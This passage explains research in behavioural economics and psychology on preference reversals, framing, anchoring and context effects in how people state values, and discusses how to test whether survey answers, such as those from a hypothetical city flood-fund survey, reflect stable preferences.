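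Someone who sticks to such answers can lose money without ever playing. Suppose a player prefers the safer bet but prices it at 8 chips and the long shot at 14, and will trade at those prices. The experimenter sells him the long shot for 14 chips, swaps it for the safer bet he prefers, and buys that back for 8. He is now 6 chips poorer and holds no bet, so the experimenter can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some participants stuck to their answers and could be turned into "money pumps" of this kind.

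### Economists try to remove it

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott thought the finding was probably an artefact. In 1979 they published experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, including that the psychologists who ran the original studies might have made participants behave oddly. Grether and Plott paid people according to their decisions, controlled for changes in income and for the order of the tasks, let people say they were indifferent, looked for signs of bargaining, and had economists run the sessions.

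The reversals survived most attempts to eliminate them. Among people who chose the safer bet, 56% reversed when the bets were imaginary and 70% when they were real. Werner Pommerehne and colleagues then raised the payoffs and still found many reversals. Robert Reilly put the cash on a desk in front of the participants, which lowered the rate somewhat. Peter Knez and Vernon Smith let participants trade the bets in a market, and the effect remained. It disappeared only in the repeated markets with harsh penalties that defenders of stable preferences cite.

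### Tracing the reversal to the price

A reversal could mean either of two things. Let S be the safer bet and L the long shot, and suppose that pricing really is equivalent to choosing, so that the player is indifferent between each bet and its price. His answers then imply

$$C_S \sim S \succ L \sim C_L > C_S$$

where $\sim$ means indifference. His preferences run in a circle, which violates transitivity. The alternative is that his preferences are in order but his stated price is not the sum he treats as equal to the bet when he has to choose.

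Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found a way to tell these apart in 1990. They picked a sum of money, X, between the two prices a person had given for the bets, and had the person choose between X and each bet.

| Long shot or X? | Safer bet or X? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | X | The preferences are circular |
| X | X | The long shot's price was too high |
| Long shot | Safer bet | The safer bet's price was too low |
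| X | Safer bet | Both prices were off |

Only 10% of the reversals were circular. Nearly two-thirds occurred because people priced the long shot too high relative to their own choices. Most participants therefore seem to have had orderly preferences within each method of asking, but those preferences differed between methods.

Tversky and his co-authors explain the high prices by compatibility: a feature counts for more when it comes in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so someone naming a price tends to start from the prize and adjust downwards for the risk, usually not far enough. A small model shows how this can reverse a ranking. Ignore the losses, and score each bet by its chance of winning, $p$, and by its prize as a fraction of the larger prize, $m$:

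$$\text{score} = w\,m + (1 - w)\,p$$

For the safer bet, $m = 0.15$ and $p = 0.92$. For the long shot, $m = 1$ and $p = 0.17$. If the weight on money, $w$, is 0.4 when the player chooses between the bets, the safer bet scores higher, 0.61 to 0.50. If $w$ rises to 0.6 when the player sets a price, the long shot scores higher, 0.67 to 0.46. The player sees the same chances and prizes in both tasks and changes only the weights.

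Several experiments support this explanation. Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky replaced some of the cash prizes with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the cinema, which should weaken the link between price and prize. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%. David Schkade and Eric Johnson used a computer to record what people looked at. Those who reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while for the others that share was nearly the same in both tasks. The explanation also predicts reversals where no risk is involved. When people compared $1,600 in a year and a half with $2,500 in five years, they chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but put a higher price on the later one 75% of the time.

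Compatibility cannot fully explain the reversals, since 24% of the answers still reversed without cash prizes. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988) proposed a further cause, prominence: people give more weight to the most important feature when they choose than when they have to work out an exact trade-off. In one example, road-safety programme X would hold deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, while programme Y would allow 570 deaths but cost $12 million. When people were asked to choose, 67% chose X. Other groups saw the same table with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Someone who wrote $30 million for X would presumably reject it at $55 million. By that reasoning, only 4% preferred X. Depending on which question was asked, a minister could report that two-thirds of the public would spend an extra $43 million to save 70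 lives, or that almost nobody would.

Julie Irwin and colleagues found the same conflict with environmental values. People tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but to name a higher price for the computer. 41% of participants showed this reversal. Cleaner air is easier to justify as a choice, and computers have familiar prices.

Some psychologists accept all these results but deny that the underlying values change. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues studied people choosing and rating apartments. They argue that people change their weights or strategies between tasks while the value they place on each feature remains constant. The small model above has this structure. *Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values* (1989) attributes the changes to a later step, in which people translate an inner evaluation into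 a price, a rating or a choice. Slovic objects that an earlier version of expression theory allows for reversals without predicting the various effects of compatibility. Even if the rival theories are right, stable values for single features are of little use to a council that doesn't know which weights to apply to them.

### What the person asking controls

The response mode is one item on a much longer list. In *Knowing What You Want*, which first appeared in 1980, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein catalogued the ways in which an elicitor, the person asking, can affect the values that people express. They put them under four headings:

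- Defining the issue. The elicitor decides whether there is a problem at all, which options and consequences to mention, what to call them, how to measure the values, and whether to break the problem into parts.
- Controlling the respondent's perspective. The elicitor can make some considerations more noticeable or more important than others, and picks the moment to ask.
- Changing confidence in the answer. Respondents may mistake the elicitor's suggestion for their own view, or come to think their views more coherent than they are.
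- Changing the respondent. Questions can destroy a perspective the person had, create a new one, or deepen an old one.

Nobody can avoid the influence under the first heading, because the city has to call its scheme something, and "flood relief" and "rebuilding by the river" will bring different things to mind. The influences under the other headings are harder to detect in a finished survey, because the respondent may leave with a firm opinion and not remember that they didn't have one before.

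In a 2006 chapter, Fischhoff and colleagues sorted such influences by the person, the thing to be valued, the response mode and the surrounding context. They point out that psychologists first saw most of these influences as nuisances to control, and began studying them for their own sake when they proved hard to eliminate. The experiments below follow a similar order, starting with the question.

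### The question

The replication evidence here is unusually good. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues published Many Labs, which ran the same set of classic experiments on 36 samples totalling more than 6,000 people. Four of the experiments concerned the wording, framing, scale and order of questions, and all four effects replicated.

In the wording experiment that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 46% of Americans said the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy. When pollsters asked another sample whether the country should allow such speeches, 62% said no. Forbidding and not allowing have the same effect on a speaker, but "forbid" sounds harsher. The gap was even larger in the Many Labs replication.

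Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem is the standard test of framing. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and people choose between two programmes. In one version, the first programme will save 200 people, while the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72% chose the certain programme. In the other version, 400 people will die under the first programme, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Only 22% chose the certain programme, although the outcomes are the same in both versions. Some researchers argue that the choice of frame itself gives people information. Many Labs found an effect a little over half the original size, which is still large.

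The numbers printed on a rating scale can also change the answer. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults in 1991 how successful they had been in life, on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34% placed themselves at 5 or below. When they ran from −5 to 5, only 13% placed themselves at the equivalent points. People apparently took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of success when it was next to a 0, and outright failure when it was next to a −5. Many Labs repeated a different Schwarz experiment, in which the range of answers on the form changed how much television people reported watching, and found an effect almost exactly as large as the original.

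The order of questions can also change the answers. In a classic 1948 poll, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley report, about 37% of Americans would admit Communist reporters to the United States when that question came first. The figure rose to 73% when people had just said whether American reporters should be able to work in the Soviet Union. Most had said yes for American reporters and then felt bound to say the same for Communist ones. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and got about 55% and 75%. Over those 32 years, support had risen 18 points when the question came first but had barely changed when it came second. So the size of an order effect in one decade may be a poor guide to its size in another.

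Willingness to pay also depends on wording. Satterfield, writing on environmental values, cites many studies in which subtle rewording changed the sum people stated or reversed their initial preference.

A question can also set a reference point, the position from which people count gains and losses. Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked for the lowest price they would accept for it. Other students, who had no mug, chose between a mug and each of a range of sums. Both groups would leave with either a mug or cash, so they faced the same decision. The median owner wanted $7.12, while the median student without a mug switched to the money at $3.12. Plott and Kathryn Zeiler later eliminated the gap for mugs by training participants, giving them paid practice and keeping their decisions anonymous. Other economists used a similar procedure and still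 found a gap for lottery tickets. The effect is easy to produce, but its size depends a good deal on the procedure.

The evidence that adding an option changes people's choices is more mixed. Itamar Simonson and Tversky offered people either $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When the choice also included a plainly worse pen, which almost nobody wanted, 46% took the elegant one. This breaks the rule that adding an option cannot increase the share of people who choose another. Marketing researchers call the increase the decoy effect. In 2014, however, Shane Frederick and colleagues found that decoys worked fairly well when people compared options by numbers in a table but rarely when they could see or taste them. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which only 11 clearly succeeded. Designers of surveys that list options by their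 features still cannot dismiss the problem, because such lists are more like the numerical tables.

The price people will pay for something also changes with the surrounding options. Johansson and colleagues describe experiments in which people could pay to avoid pain. With a fixed amount of cash and two levels of pain, they consistently paid more to avoid the worse one. But when the researchers varied the other pains or the cash available, the price people paid to avoid the same pain changed greatly and in predictable directions. A participant might pay 20p to avoid it and, a few minutes later, 40p.

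### The setting

Many people state a higher value to an interviewer than on a form. Christopher Leggett and colleagues (2003) asked visitors to Fort Sumter, a historic site in South Carolina, what the visit was worth to them. The sums were 23% to 29% higher in face-to-face interviews than on forms that visitors filled in themselves. However, Henrik Lindhjem and Ståle Navrud compared interviews with an internet survey about protecting Norwegian forests and found no significant difference in what people would pay.

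Francisco Alpízar, Fredrik Carlsson and Olof Johansson-Stenman separated the effect of an audience from the effect of real money at a national park in Costa Rica. Some visitors made an actual donation, and others said what they would donate. Actual donations were 25% higher when visitors gave in front of the person asking than when they gave in private. Hypothetical donations were much larger than actual ones, but an audience made about the same difference to both. As with the web form and the doorstep appeal for the flood fund, a change of audience changes behaviour as well as survey answers, so its effect is not simply a fault in the survey.

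A picture of an audience has much less effect than a real one. In 2006 Melissa Bateson and colleagues reported that people put nearly three times as much money into an office honesty box for drinks when a picture of eyes hung above it. Stephanie Northover and colleagues combined the later experiments in 2017 and found no overall effect of such pictures on generosity.

Paying people for their decisions affects hypothetical bias but does little to reduce inconsistency. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments in 1999 and found that incentives often made answers less variable, but that no replicated study had removed violations of rational choice simply by raising the stakes. Grether and Plott's results support the same conclusion.

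Time to think makes more difference. Joseph Cook and colleagues asked people in four countries what they would pay for vaccines. Some had to answer during the interview, while others could think about it overnight. Those who had the night gave lower answers in all four countries, and earlier studies had found reductions of 30% to 40%. In Vietnam, they also contradicted themselves less often. Few surveys give people extra time, probably because a second visit is expensive, but the effect is more consistent than most others in this area.

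Defaults, meaning what happens if the person does nothing, can have an even stronger effect. A box already ticked at $20 on the flood survey would be a default. In 2003 Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, and when they had to opt out, 82% remained donors. A third group had no default and had to pick an answer, and 79% chose to donate. Because this is close to the opt-out figure, it suggests that the opt-in version distorted the result. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) averaged 58 default experiments and found an effect of 0.68 standard deviations, with wide variation between studies. The true average is probably smaller, since studies that find no effect are harder to publish.

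### The person

The evidence that passing moods distort considered answers is weaker than its fame suggests. In 1983 Schwarz and Gerald Clore interviewed fewer than 100 people by telephone on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. The average was nearly two points higher on a ten-point scale on sunny days, unless the interviewer had mentioned the weather first. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless examined answers from more than a million Americans and found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction. Strong emotions may still influence answers, and Fischhoff and colleagues thought in 2006 that research had begun to explain how feelings shape preferences. But ordinary good and bad days probably make little difference to a survey's averages.

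Fatigue shows up mostly as a loss of effort. Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak varied the position of questions in a web survey and found that people answered later questions faster, more briefly and more uniformly. But Stephane Hess and colleagues re-examined a range of choice experiments in 2012 and found little sign that respondents tired as the choices went on. In 2016, 23 laboratories jointly tested a broader theory, that self-control runs down with use, and found an effect close to zero.

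Unlike familiarity with a task, knowledge ought to change some answers, such as that of the resident who was wrong about state compensation. But familiarity can also affect people's choices. John List gave people at a sports-card show one of two small items of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. About half should have preferred the other item and accepted, but only about 23% of ordinary visitors did, compared with about 45% of professional dealers. Dealers may differ from visitors in other ways, but in a later, smaller experiment List gave randomly chosen people extra trading experience, and they also became more willing to swap.

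### Who is easiest to move

Most researchers expect these effects to be largest when people have weak prior preferences or are valuing something unfamiliar. The evidence on unfamiliar goods is fairly good. In 2002, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies that compared what people would accept to give something up with what they would pay to get it. The gap was widest for goods that have no market, smaller for ordinary products and smallest for forms of money. It was no smaller in experiments with real payments than in hypothetical ones. People also need to be familiar with the form of the answer. An angler may know which of two rivers he would rather keep clean but not how to put a price on either.

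The evidence that weak preferences are easier to sway is less secure. Jon Krosnick and Schuman tested this in 1988 with more than two dozen experiments on the form, wording and order of survey questions. For the most part, people who held their views intensely, thought the issue important or felt certain were swayed as easily as everyone else. The clearest exception was that offering a middle option attracted mainly people with weak views. An interviewer who asks "How sure are you?" therefore learns less than one might hope about how stable an answer is.

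A small influence is more likely to change people's answers when the options are closely matched. The two casino bets had equal average payoffs, and experimenters generally look for such pairs because a small influence can change which one people choose. In a common statistical model of choice, an influence that raises support from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5. Applied to a proposal that already has 95% support, the same influence raises it to about 97%. No wording of the flood survey is likely to make residents prefer that the homes stay flooded, but the wording might well determine whether they say $15 or $25.

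In the table below, a check means a comparison between randomly assigned groups unless it says otherwise.

| Factor | Typical effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Response mode | 40% to 50% of answers reverse on well-chosen pairs of bets | Ask the same people to choose and to price, then compare rankings |
| Wording | 16 points between "forbid" and "not allow" | Use two wordings with the same meaning |
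| Gain or loss frame | 50 points in the disease problem, roughly half as strong in replications | Describe the same outcomes both ways |
| Reference point | Owners ask about twice what others think the item is worth | Ask some people what they would accept and others what they would rather have |
| Response scale | 21 points between two numberings | Vary the numbers and range on the form |
| Question order | 20 to 36 points for linked questions | Rotate the order |
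| Added inferior option | About 10 points, often none | Show the list with and without the extra option |
| Interviewer or audience | About 25%, sometimes none | Let some people answer in private |
| Default | 40 points for organ donation, usually less | Include a version with no default |
| Time to think | Stated sums fall by 30% to 40% overnight | Let some people answer the next day |
| Mood | Close to none for everyday variation | Spread interviews over several days |
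| Fatigue | Faster, shorter and more uniform answers | Move key questions between early and late positions |
| Familiarity | 45% of dealers swap, against 23% of visitors | Record experience and compare experienced with inexperienced people |

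## What a failed test shows

A failed invariance test may mean that respondents contradicted themselves, or that the researcher asked two different questions without noticing. A pass can also mislead, because people can give very orderly answers that are all based on an arbitrary number.

### Answering a different question

Suppose a resident would give $20 to repair 100 homes and $20 to repair 1,000. She may think the city could never afford to repair 1,000 homes properly and so assume the larger scheme means a coat of paint for each. Her equal answers are then sensible, but the second is about a different scheme from the one proposed.

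*Construal Processes in Preference Assessment* (Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick, 1999) describes two ways people come to evaluate a different offer from the one they were given. Survey questions usually leave a lot out, so people add features until the question seems real enough to answer. Everyday choices usually have too many features to consider, so people ignore some until they can manage the rest. People who misunderstand or distrust an offer may do either. Schwarz (2006) treats this idea, that people respond to a situation as they see it, as a hallmark of social psychology.

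People can fail a correspondence test because they understood the same offer differently in two settings. Suppose a city uses exactly the same words in a survey and in an appeal for money. A resident answering the survey at home may wonder who will manage the money and assume the worst. When a neighbour brings the appeal to her door and waits for an answer, she may read only the headline. A gap between her two answers would then be weak evidence that she misreported her values.

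In the early 1990s David Schkade and John Payne had people think aloud while they answered a version of the bird survey. Some tried to work out what each household would owe if everyone did their part. Others compared the request with their usual gifts to charity, and some admitted they had made up a number. Usual gifts, like a fixed budget for good causes, do not grow with the number of birds.

But misunderstanding cannot explain every weak response to quantity. In a 1998 study, Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff asked people what they would pay for smaller and larger amounts of familiar household goods such as toilet paper, applesauce and tuna. The difference in price between the two amounts was 2.5 times as large when each person valued both as when separate groups valued one each.

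Researchers could also explain away every failure, since an inventive researcher can always think of a misreading that would make the answers sensible. A claim that respondents misread the question needs its own evidence, such as their descriptions of the scheme they had in mind. If the people who described the flood fund correctly would pay more for 1,000 homes and the others would not, the question was probably at fault, although the people who understood it may also have been more careful in general.

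### When the wording is a clue

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that researchers often misjudge which differences are irrelevant, because people learn something from how a speaker phrases things.

A doctor can describe an operation as having an 80% survival rate or a 20% mortality rate. The two are logically equivalent, but speakers tend to mention whichever feature is higher than usual and to describe things they like in positive terms. A patient who hears about a 20% mortality rate can therefore reasonably guess that similar operations have lower mortality rates, or that the doctor has doubts about this one. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

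In 2017 they and two colleagues, Lim Leong and Johannes Müller-Trede, tested whether such guesses could produce a framing effect by themselves. People usually rate a basketball player more highly when they read about the shots he made than when they read about the shots he missed. In the first stage of the experiment, participants read one of these descriptions and estimated how well the average player shoots. Those who read about shots made gave a lower average. In the second stage, the researchers gave each estimate to a new participant as background, along with a neutral description of the player. A player who makes half his shots looks good if the average is 40% and poor if it is 60%, and the new participants did rate the player more highly when their estimate came from someone who had read about shots made. They had seen neither original description, so the difference in their ratings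 must have come from the estimated averages.

Sher and McKenzie found something similar in 2014 with options that people saw together or alone. Participants set salaries for applicants to a programming job. One applicant had written 70 programs in the relevant language, and the other had written 10 but had better grades. People who saw both offered more to the one with 70 programs, but when people saw only one applicant, the one with better grades got higher offers. Few people know whether 10 programs is a lot, and those who saw a single applicant based their idea of a typical number partly on that applicant. When the researchers gave these inferences to new participants as facts, the same reversal appeared.

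Information leakage probably explains much of the framing effect when someone has plausibly chosen the wording and the listener lacks background facts. It also fits the effect of defaults. McKenzie and colleagues found that people who favour organ donation are more likely to make it the default, so a pre-ticked box works partly as advice. Leakage explains much less of the casino results, because players saw the same chances and prizes whether they were choosing between bets or pricing them. The experiments on basketball players and job applicants do not show how much of the effect in the disease problem comes from inference. Sher and McKenzie accept that some effects of context may have no rational explanation.

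Researchers can test whether respondents are taking information from the wording by telling them that a coin toss decided it, or by giving everyone the missing averages. If the effect disappears, respondents were reacting to information, and the researcher was wrong to call the difference irrelevant. The respondents' values may have been stable.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary number

The best-known evidence that a pass may mean little comes from six experiments in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). In the first, 55 business students looked at six products, such as a cordless keyboard and a bottle of wine. For each product, they wrote down whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

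| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest fifth of students** | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| **Highest fifth of students** | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with high social security numbers would pay about three times as much for a keyboard as students with low numbers, though the number has nothing to do with what a keyboard is worth. Their answers were still orderly, in that more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one.

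Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might find anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the average wine, and anything from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If the first question happens to be whether she would pay $25 for the average wine, she could answer yes or no. Once she has said yes, she can see that the rare one must be worth more than $25, so a largely accidental first answer constrains all the later ones.

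The other experiments ruled out several obvious objections. In the second, 132 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listened to an unpleasant high-pitched sound and then stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear it again, so they knew exactly what they were pricing. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents asked for 40. Everyone wanted more for longer sounds, on average 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 for 30 seconds and 66 for a minute. After nine rounds with real payments, the two groups' prices were no closer together.

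The third experiment raised the stakes tenfold and again used social security numbers. It also found that the order of the sounds mattered: people who priced a 100-second sound first asked for $3.78, while people who priced it after two longer sounds asked for $2.01. In the fourth, participants bid against one another in small groups. Bids converged within each group, but groups that had started from different numbers stayed apart, so bidding spread the influence of the arbitrary number within each group instead of correcting it.

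When participants ranked the sound among other nuisances, such as missing a bus, the starting number made no difference. It seems to have changed the price people put on the sound but not how annoying they found it. Research on perception has found a similar pattern. People who assign numbers to the loudness of tones differ greatly in the numbers they use but agree fairly well on the ratios. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade compare stated payments to these loudness numbers. Ariely and colleagues reply that people do know what a dollar is worth in terms of other small pleasures. In their sixth experiment, the starting number also had an effect when no money was involved. Participants chose between listening to the sound and drinking a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink. Those who had first considered one minute of sound would endure up to 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, and those who had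 first considered three minutes would endure up to 162 seconds.

Sometimes people do not know whether they should pay or be paid. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) describes a study about a professor's poetry reading. Students who had first considered paying to attend later tended to offer money, while those who had first considered being paid tended to ask for it.

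An older argument by the economist Gary Becker makes the same point without any psychology. Imagine a shopper with $60 who divides it at random between apples and everything else. If apples cost $p$ dollars each, she can buy anything from none to $60/p$, so on average she buys

$$\frac{60}{2p} = \frac{30}{p}$$

At $2 she buys 15 apples on average, and at $3 she buys 10. She buys fewer when the price rises, as economic theory predicts, although she has no preferences.

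Later researchers have found much smaller effects from arbitrary starting numbers. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the procedure in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019) had 316 people roll a die to produce a price and then value a bottle of wine. People whose rolled prices were in the highest fifth asked for only 7% more than people whose prices were in the lowest fifth, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. At the upper end of the study's margin of error, raising the starting price by €1 would raise the valuation by about 14 cents.

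Not every reported failure to repeat the original result was real. *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013), a post on the research methods blog Data Colada, argues that a later team misread its own findings, which fitted the original perfectly well. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) probably gives the fairest summary. It combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early experiments. The effect was larger when the starting number was not random. Respondents may have taken such numbers as hints about the real price, which would make part of the effect another case of information leakage.

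A resident's value for the flood fund is probably less settled than her value for a bottle of wine, so the city has some reason to worry that starting numbers will affect the answers. Suppose that residents who first consider $15 state values of $16 for 100 homes and $28 for 1,000, while those who first consider $40 state $40 and $70. Both groups pass a scope test, and both value the larger scheme at 1.75 times the smaller one. The council could use that ratio but not the dollar amounts, which depend on the starting number. Even the ratio may depend on it. In the auctions, the average bid for a minute of sound was 2.8 times the bid for 10 seconds among people who started from 10 cents, but 4.5 times among those who started from a dollar.

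### Real choices have the same faults

People are also inconsistent when their choices have consequences, as the casino players and lottery-ticket owners were. Economists have found several more cases by running similar studies with both hypothetical and real payments.

The form of a question can change the value people state. Michael Welsh and Gregory Poe asked what people would pay for better river flows in the Grand Canyon. The average was $91 when people said yes or no to a stated price, $46 when they picked a sum from a card, and $32 when they named a sum themselves. A similar gap appeared with real payments, although critics saw it as a flaw in surveys. When Champ and Bishop collected donations for wind power, the averages were $86 with a yes-or-no question and $36 with a card.

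Ian Bateman and colleagues found that students would pay more for a small improvement to a campus lake when they valued it before larger ones than when they valued it after them. The students had learned that the improvements were alternatives, so the order should not have mattered. Jeremy Clark and Lana Friesen then sold people real goods. A pack of orange juice fetched an average of 2.40 Canadian dollars when people valued it first, and 1.67 when they valued it after larger bundles that included it.

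Adding an inferior third option also shifts choices in both settings. Visitors to another English lake chose between a plan with 100 more birds and 30% more plant cover and a plan with 150 more birds and 20% more cover. The second plan got 52% of the choices. When the survey added a plan with 140 more birds and 15% more cover, which is worse than the second plan in both respects, the second plan's share rose to 70%. Only one of the 140 visitors who saw all three chose the new plan. The inferior pen in Simonson and Tversky's experiment had the same effect on people choosing between a real pen and real money.

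Like the lottery tickets, these parallels support using surveys to predict choices. If donors give more in reply to a yes-or-no request, a survey that removed the influence of the format would predict their donations less well. The parallels do not show that surveys will predict the amounts correctly, and hypothetical bias gives reason to expect that they often won't. The cases may also make surveys look a little more predictive than they are, because economists looking for parallels are less likely to report anomalies that appear in only one setting.

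However, the same evidence makes behavior a worse standard for judging what people value. The donations don't show whether wind power was worth $86 or $36 to the donors. Ariely and colleagues conclude that choices need not reveal true preferences, and that "market institutions that maximize consumer sovereignty need not maximize consumer welfare".

Conduct that fails a test can still be evidence of what people value. Donors gave well above zero in both formats, and the students in the keyboard experiment ranked the products in the same order whatever their social security numbers. Some conclusions hold however the question is asked, and economists have tried to build a standard of value from these alone.

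### Keeping only what no frame reverses

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule for people whose choices depend on irrelevant conditions, which they call frames. Under the rule, option $x$ is better for a person than option $y$ if she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

$$x \mathrel{P^*} y \iff \text{she chooses } y \text{ in no frame where } x \text{ is on offer}$$

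Suppose a council can pay for only one of three schemes and asks a resident to rank them in a survey. She answers three versions of the survey, which differ only in their title.

| Title of the survey | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| "Flood relief" | Homes, flood wall, park |
| "Protecting the city" | Flood wall, homes, park |
| "Places for everyone" | Homes, park, flood wall |

With only the first two versions, the rule ranks both the homes and the flood wall above the park, so the council should not choose the park. The rule doesn't rank the homes against the wall. Adding a version can remove rankings but never create them. When the third version is added, the wall no longer beats the park in every version, and the only ranking left is homes over park.

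The rankings that survive cannot be circular, unlike those in Lichtenstein and Slovic's money pumps. Suppose homes ranked above the wall, the wall above the park, and the park above homes. A resident offered all three could not choose any of them, because each ranks below another. But she does choose one, so the rankings cannot form a circle.

When applied to money, the rule gives a range. Suppose a resident values the flood fund at $15 in one frame, $25 in another, and amounts in between in other frames. Under the rule, a charge of $10 for a working fund makes her better off and a charge of $30 makes her worse off, but the effect of a $20 charge is undetermined.

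The range can be wide, and many people may have no ranking left. In the disease problem, 72% chose the certain programme in one frame and 22% in the other. If the two groups were alike, at most 22% of people would choose the certain programme in both frames, and at most 28% would choose the risky one in both. The rule could therefore rank the two programmes for no more than half of them. (The smaller effect in the replications would leave more people with a ranking.)

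The rule also keeps mistakes that people make in every frame. A resident who wrongly believes that the state compensates all flood victims may rank the homes last under every title. Bernheim and Rangel let analysts discard choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. This is reasonable for false beliefs about compensation, which the council can check. It is riskier to discard choices because they seem unwise, since analysts could then produce almost any ranking they liked.

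### Doubts about an inner preference

Other economists go further and try to work out what a person would have chosen without her errors. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach, which they call preference purification, in 2016. In their view, it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's wishes as they become choices.

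Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is at the front. A customer might take the cake when it comes first and the fruit when the fruit comes first. An economist who calls one of these choices an error has to assume that the customer has a real preference between cake and fruit that doesn't depend on which comes first.

Infante and colleagues then imagine a second customer with the same feelings, but with complete information, unlimited powers of reasoning and perfect self-control. He knows how the cake tastes and how it will affect his weight. Yet he may still feel more like cake when he sees it first. He has not miscalculated or forgotten anything, so better reasoning gives him no reason to ignore the feeling. Removing his errors does not guarantee that he will have a single, consistent preference.

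This is a strong objection to the assumption that when two answers conflict, at least one must be false. It does not apply to mistakes of fact, like the one about state compensation. It is also less damaging to Bernheim and Rangel than to the economists who try to reconstruct an ideal choice, because Bernheim and Rangel define their rule by what people choose and don't require a consistent ranking behind those choices. The objection becomes relevant to them when an analyst discards a choice for any reason other than a misunderstanding.

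In other work, Sugden proposes that economists should care about people's opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, whether or not those wants are consistent. A cafeteria that offers both cake and fruit does well by this standard however it arranges them. A council that can afford either the homes or the flood wall has a harder problem because it has to choose for everybody.

When the resident's ranking of the homes and the wall depends on the survey's title, both approaches leave the comparison open, but they differ on whether to keep looking for an answer. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, evidence that she misread one version could still settle her ranking. If Infante and colleagues are right, she may have understood every version and have no further preference that a better survey could reveal.

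### Telling the explanations apart

A test can fail in the same way because the question was bad, because the respondent hadn't formed a value, or because her value really depends on context. These causes should produce different results when a researcher clears up any misunderstanding of the question, introduces a meaningless number, or shows the respondent both of her answers.

| Explanation | After everyone has the same facts and reads the offer the same way | After a price from a roll of a die | When she sees both answers |
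|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad question** | The difference disappears | Little effect | She says that she took one version to mean something else |
| **Unformed value** | The difference remains | Her first valuation follows the number | She cannot say which is right, or changes one to fit the other |
| **Value that depends on context** | The difference remains and recurs in the same direction | Little effect | She stands by both and can say what differs between the situations |

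The most direct sign of an unformed value is a first answer that hardly depends on the price. In the fifth of Ariely and colleagues' experiments, 55% of participants said they would listen to the sound again for 10 cents and 73% said they would for 90 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. By the third round, after participants had priced two sounds, the figures were 41% and 82%. The first result is weak evidence by itself because there were only 44 participants, but it fits the idea that people acquired a price during the experiment. The third-round results alone would have suggested that they had one from the start.

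Kent Messer and colleagues found that a value can depend on context. They asked people in groups of three for the highest compulsory charge at which they would vote for a project that paid each member a known sum. People who would receive $8 accepted an average charge of $8.14 when the other two would also receive $8, but only $7.78 when the others would receive $2 and $5. People who would receive $2 accepted $2.64 when the others would receive $5 and $8. People probably cared about what the charge would do to the rest of the group, which makes the others' payoffs a relevant difference. A researcher who thought that only a person's own payoff mattered would instead call this a failure of invariance.

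Respondents' explanations need some caution, because people are good at finding reasons for what they have already said. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), who reviewed research on linguistic framing, point out that people can always reframe an issue for themselves. If a resident has considered both titles of the flood survey and still gives two answers, there is more reason to think she holds both than if she had seen only one version. But she might be defending her first answer out of politeness or pride. The evidence would be stronger if she gave the same two answers weeks later and her donations differed in the same way between the two situations.

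## How to test an elicited value, step by step

A failed test is easier to act on if the researcher knows where the answer went wrong. Fischhoff's four tasks (specifying the question, understanding it, articulating a value and expressing it) help locate the problem because each can fail separately. One resident may understand the flood fund and care a good deal about it but need an easier way to answer, having no idea how to turn that concern into dollars. A better description would help another resident who misunderstood the fund and gave a confident figure for a scheme the city never proposed.

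### Write down the use, then the question

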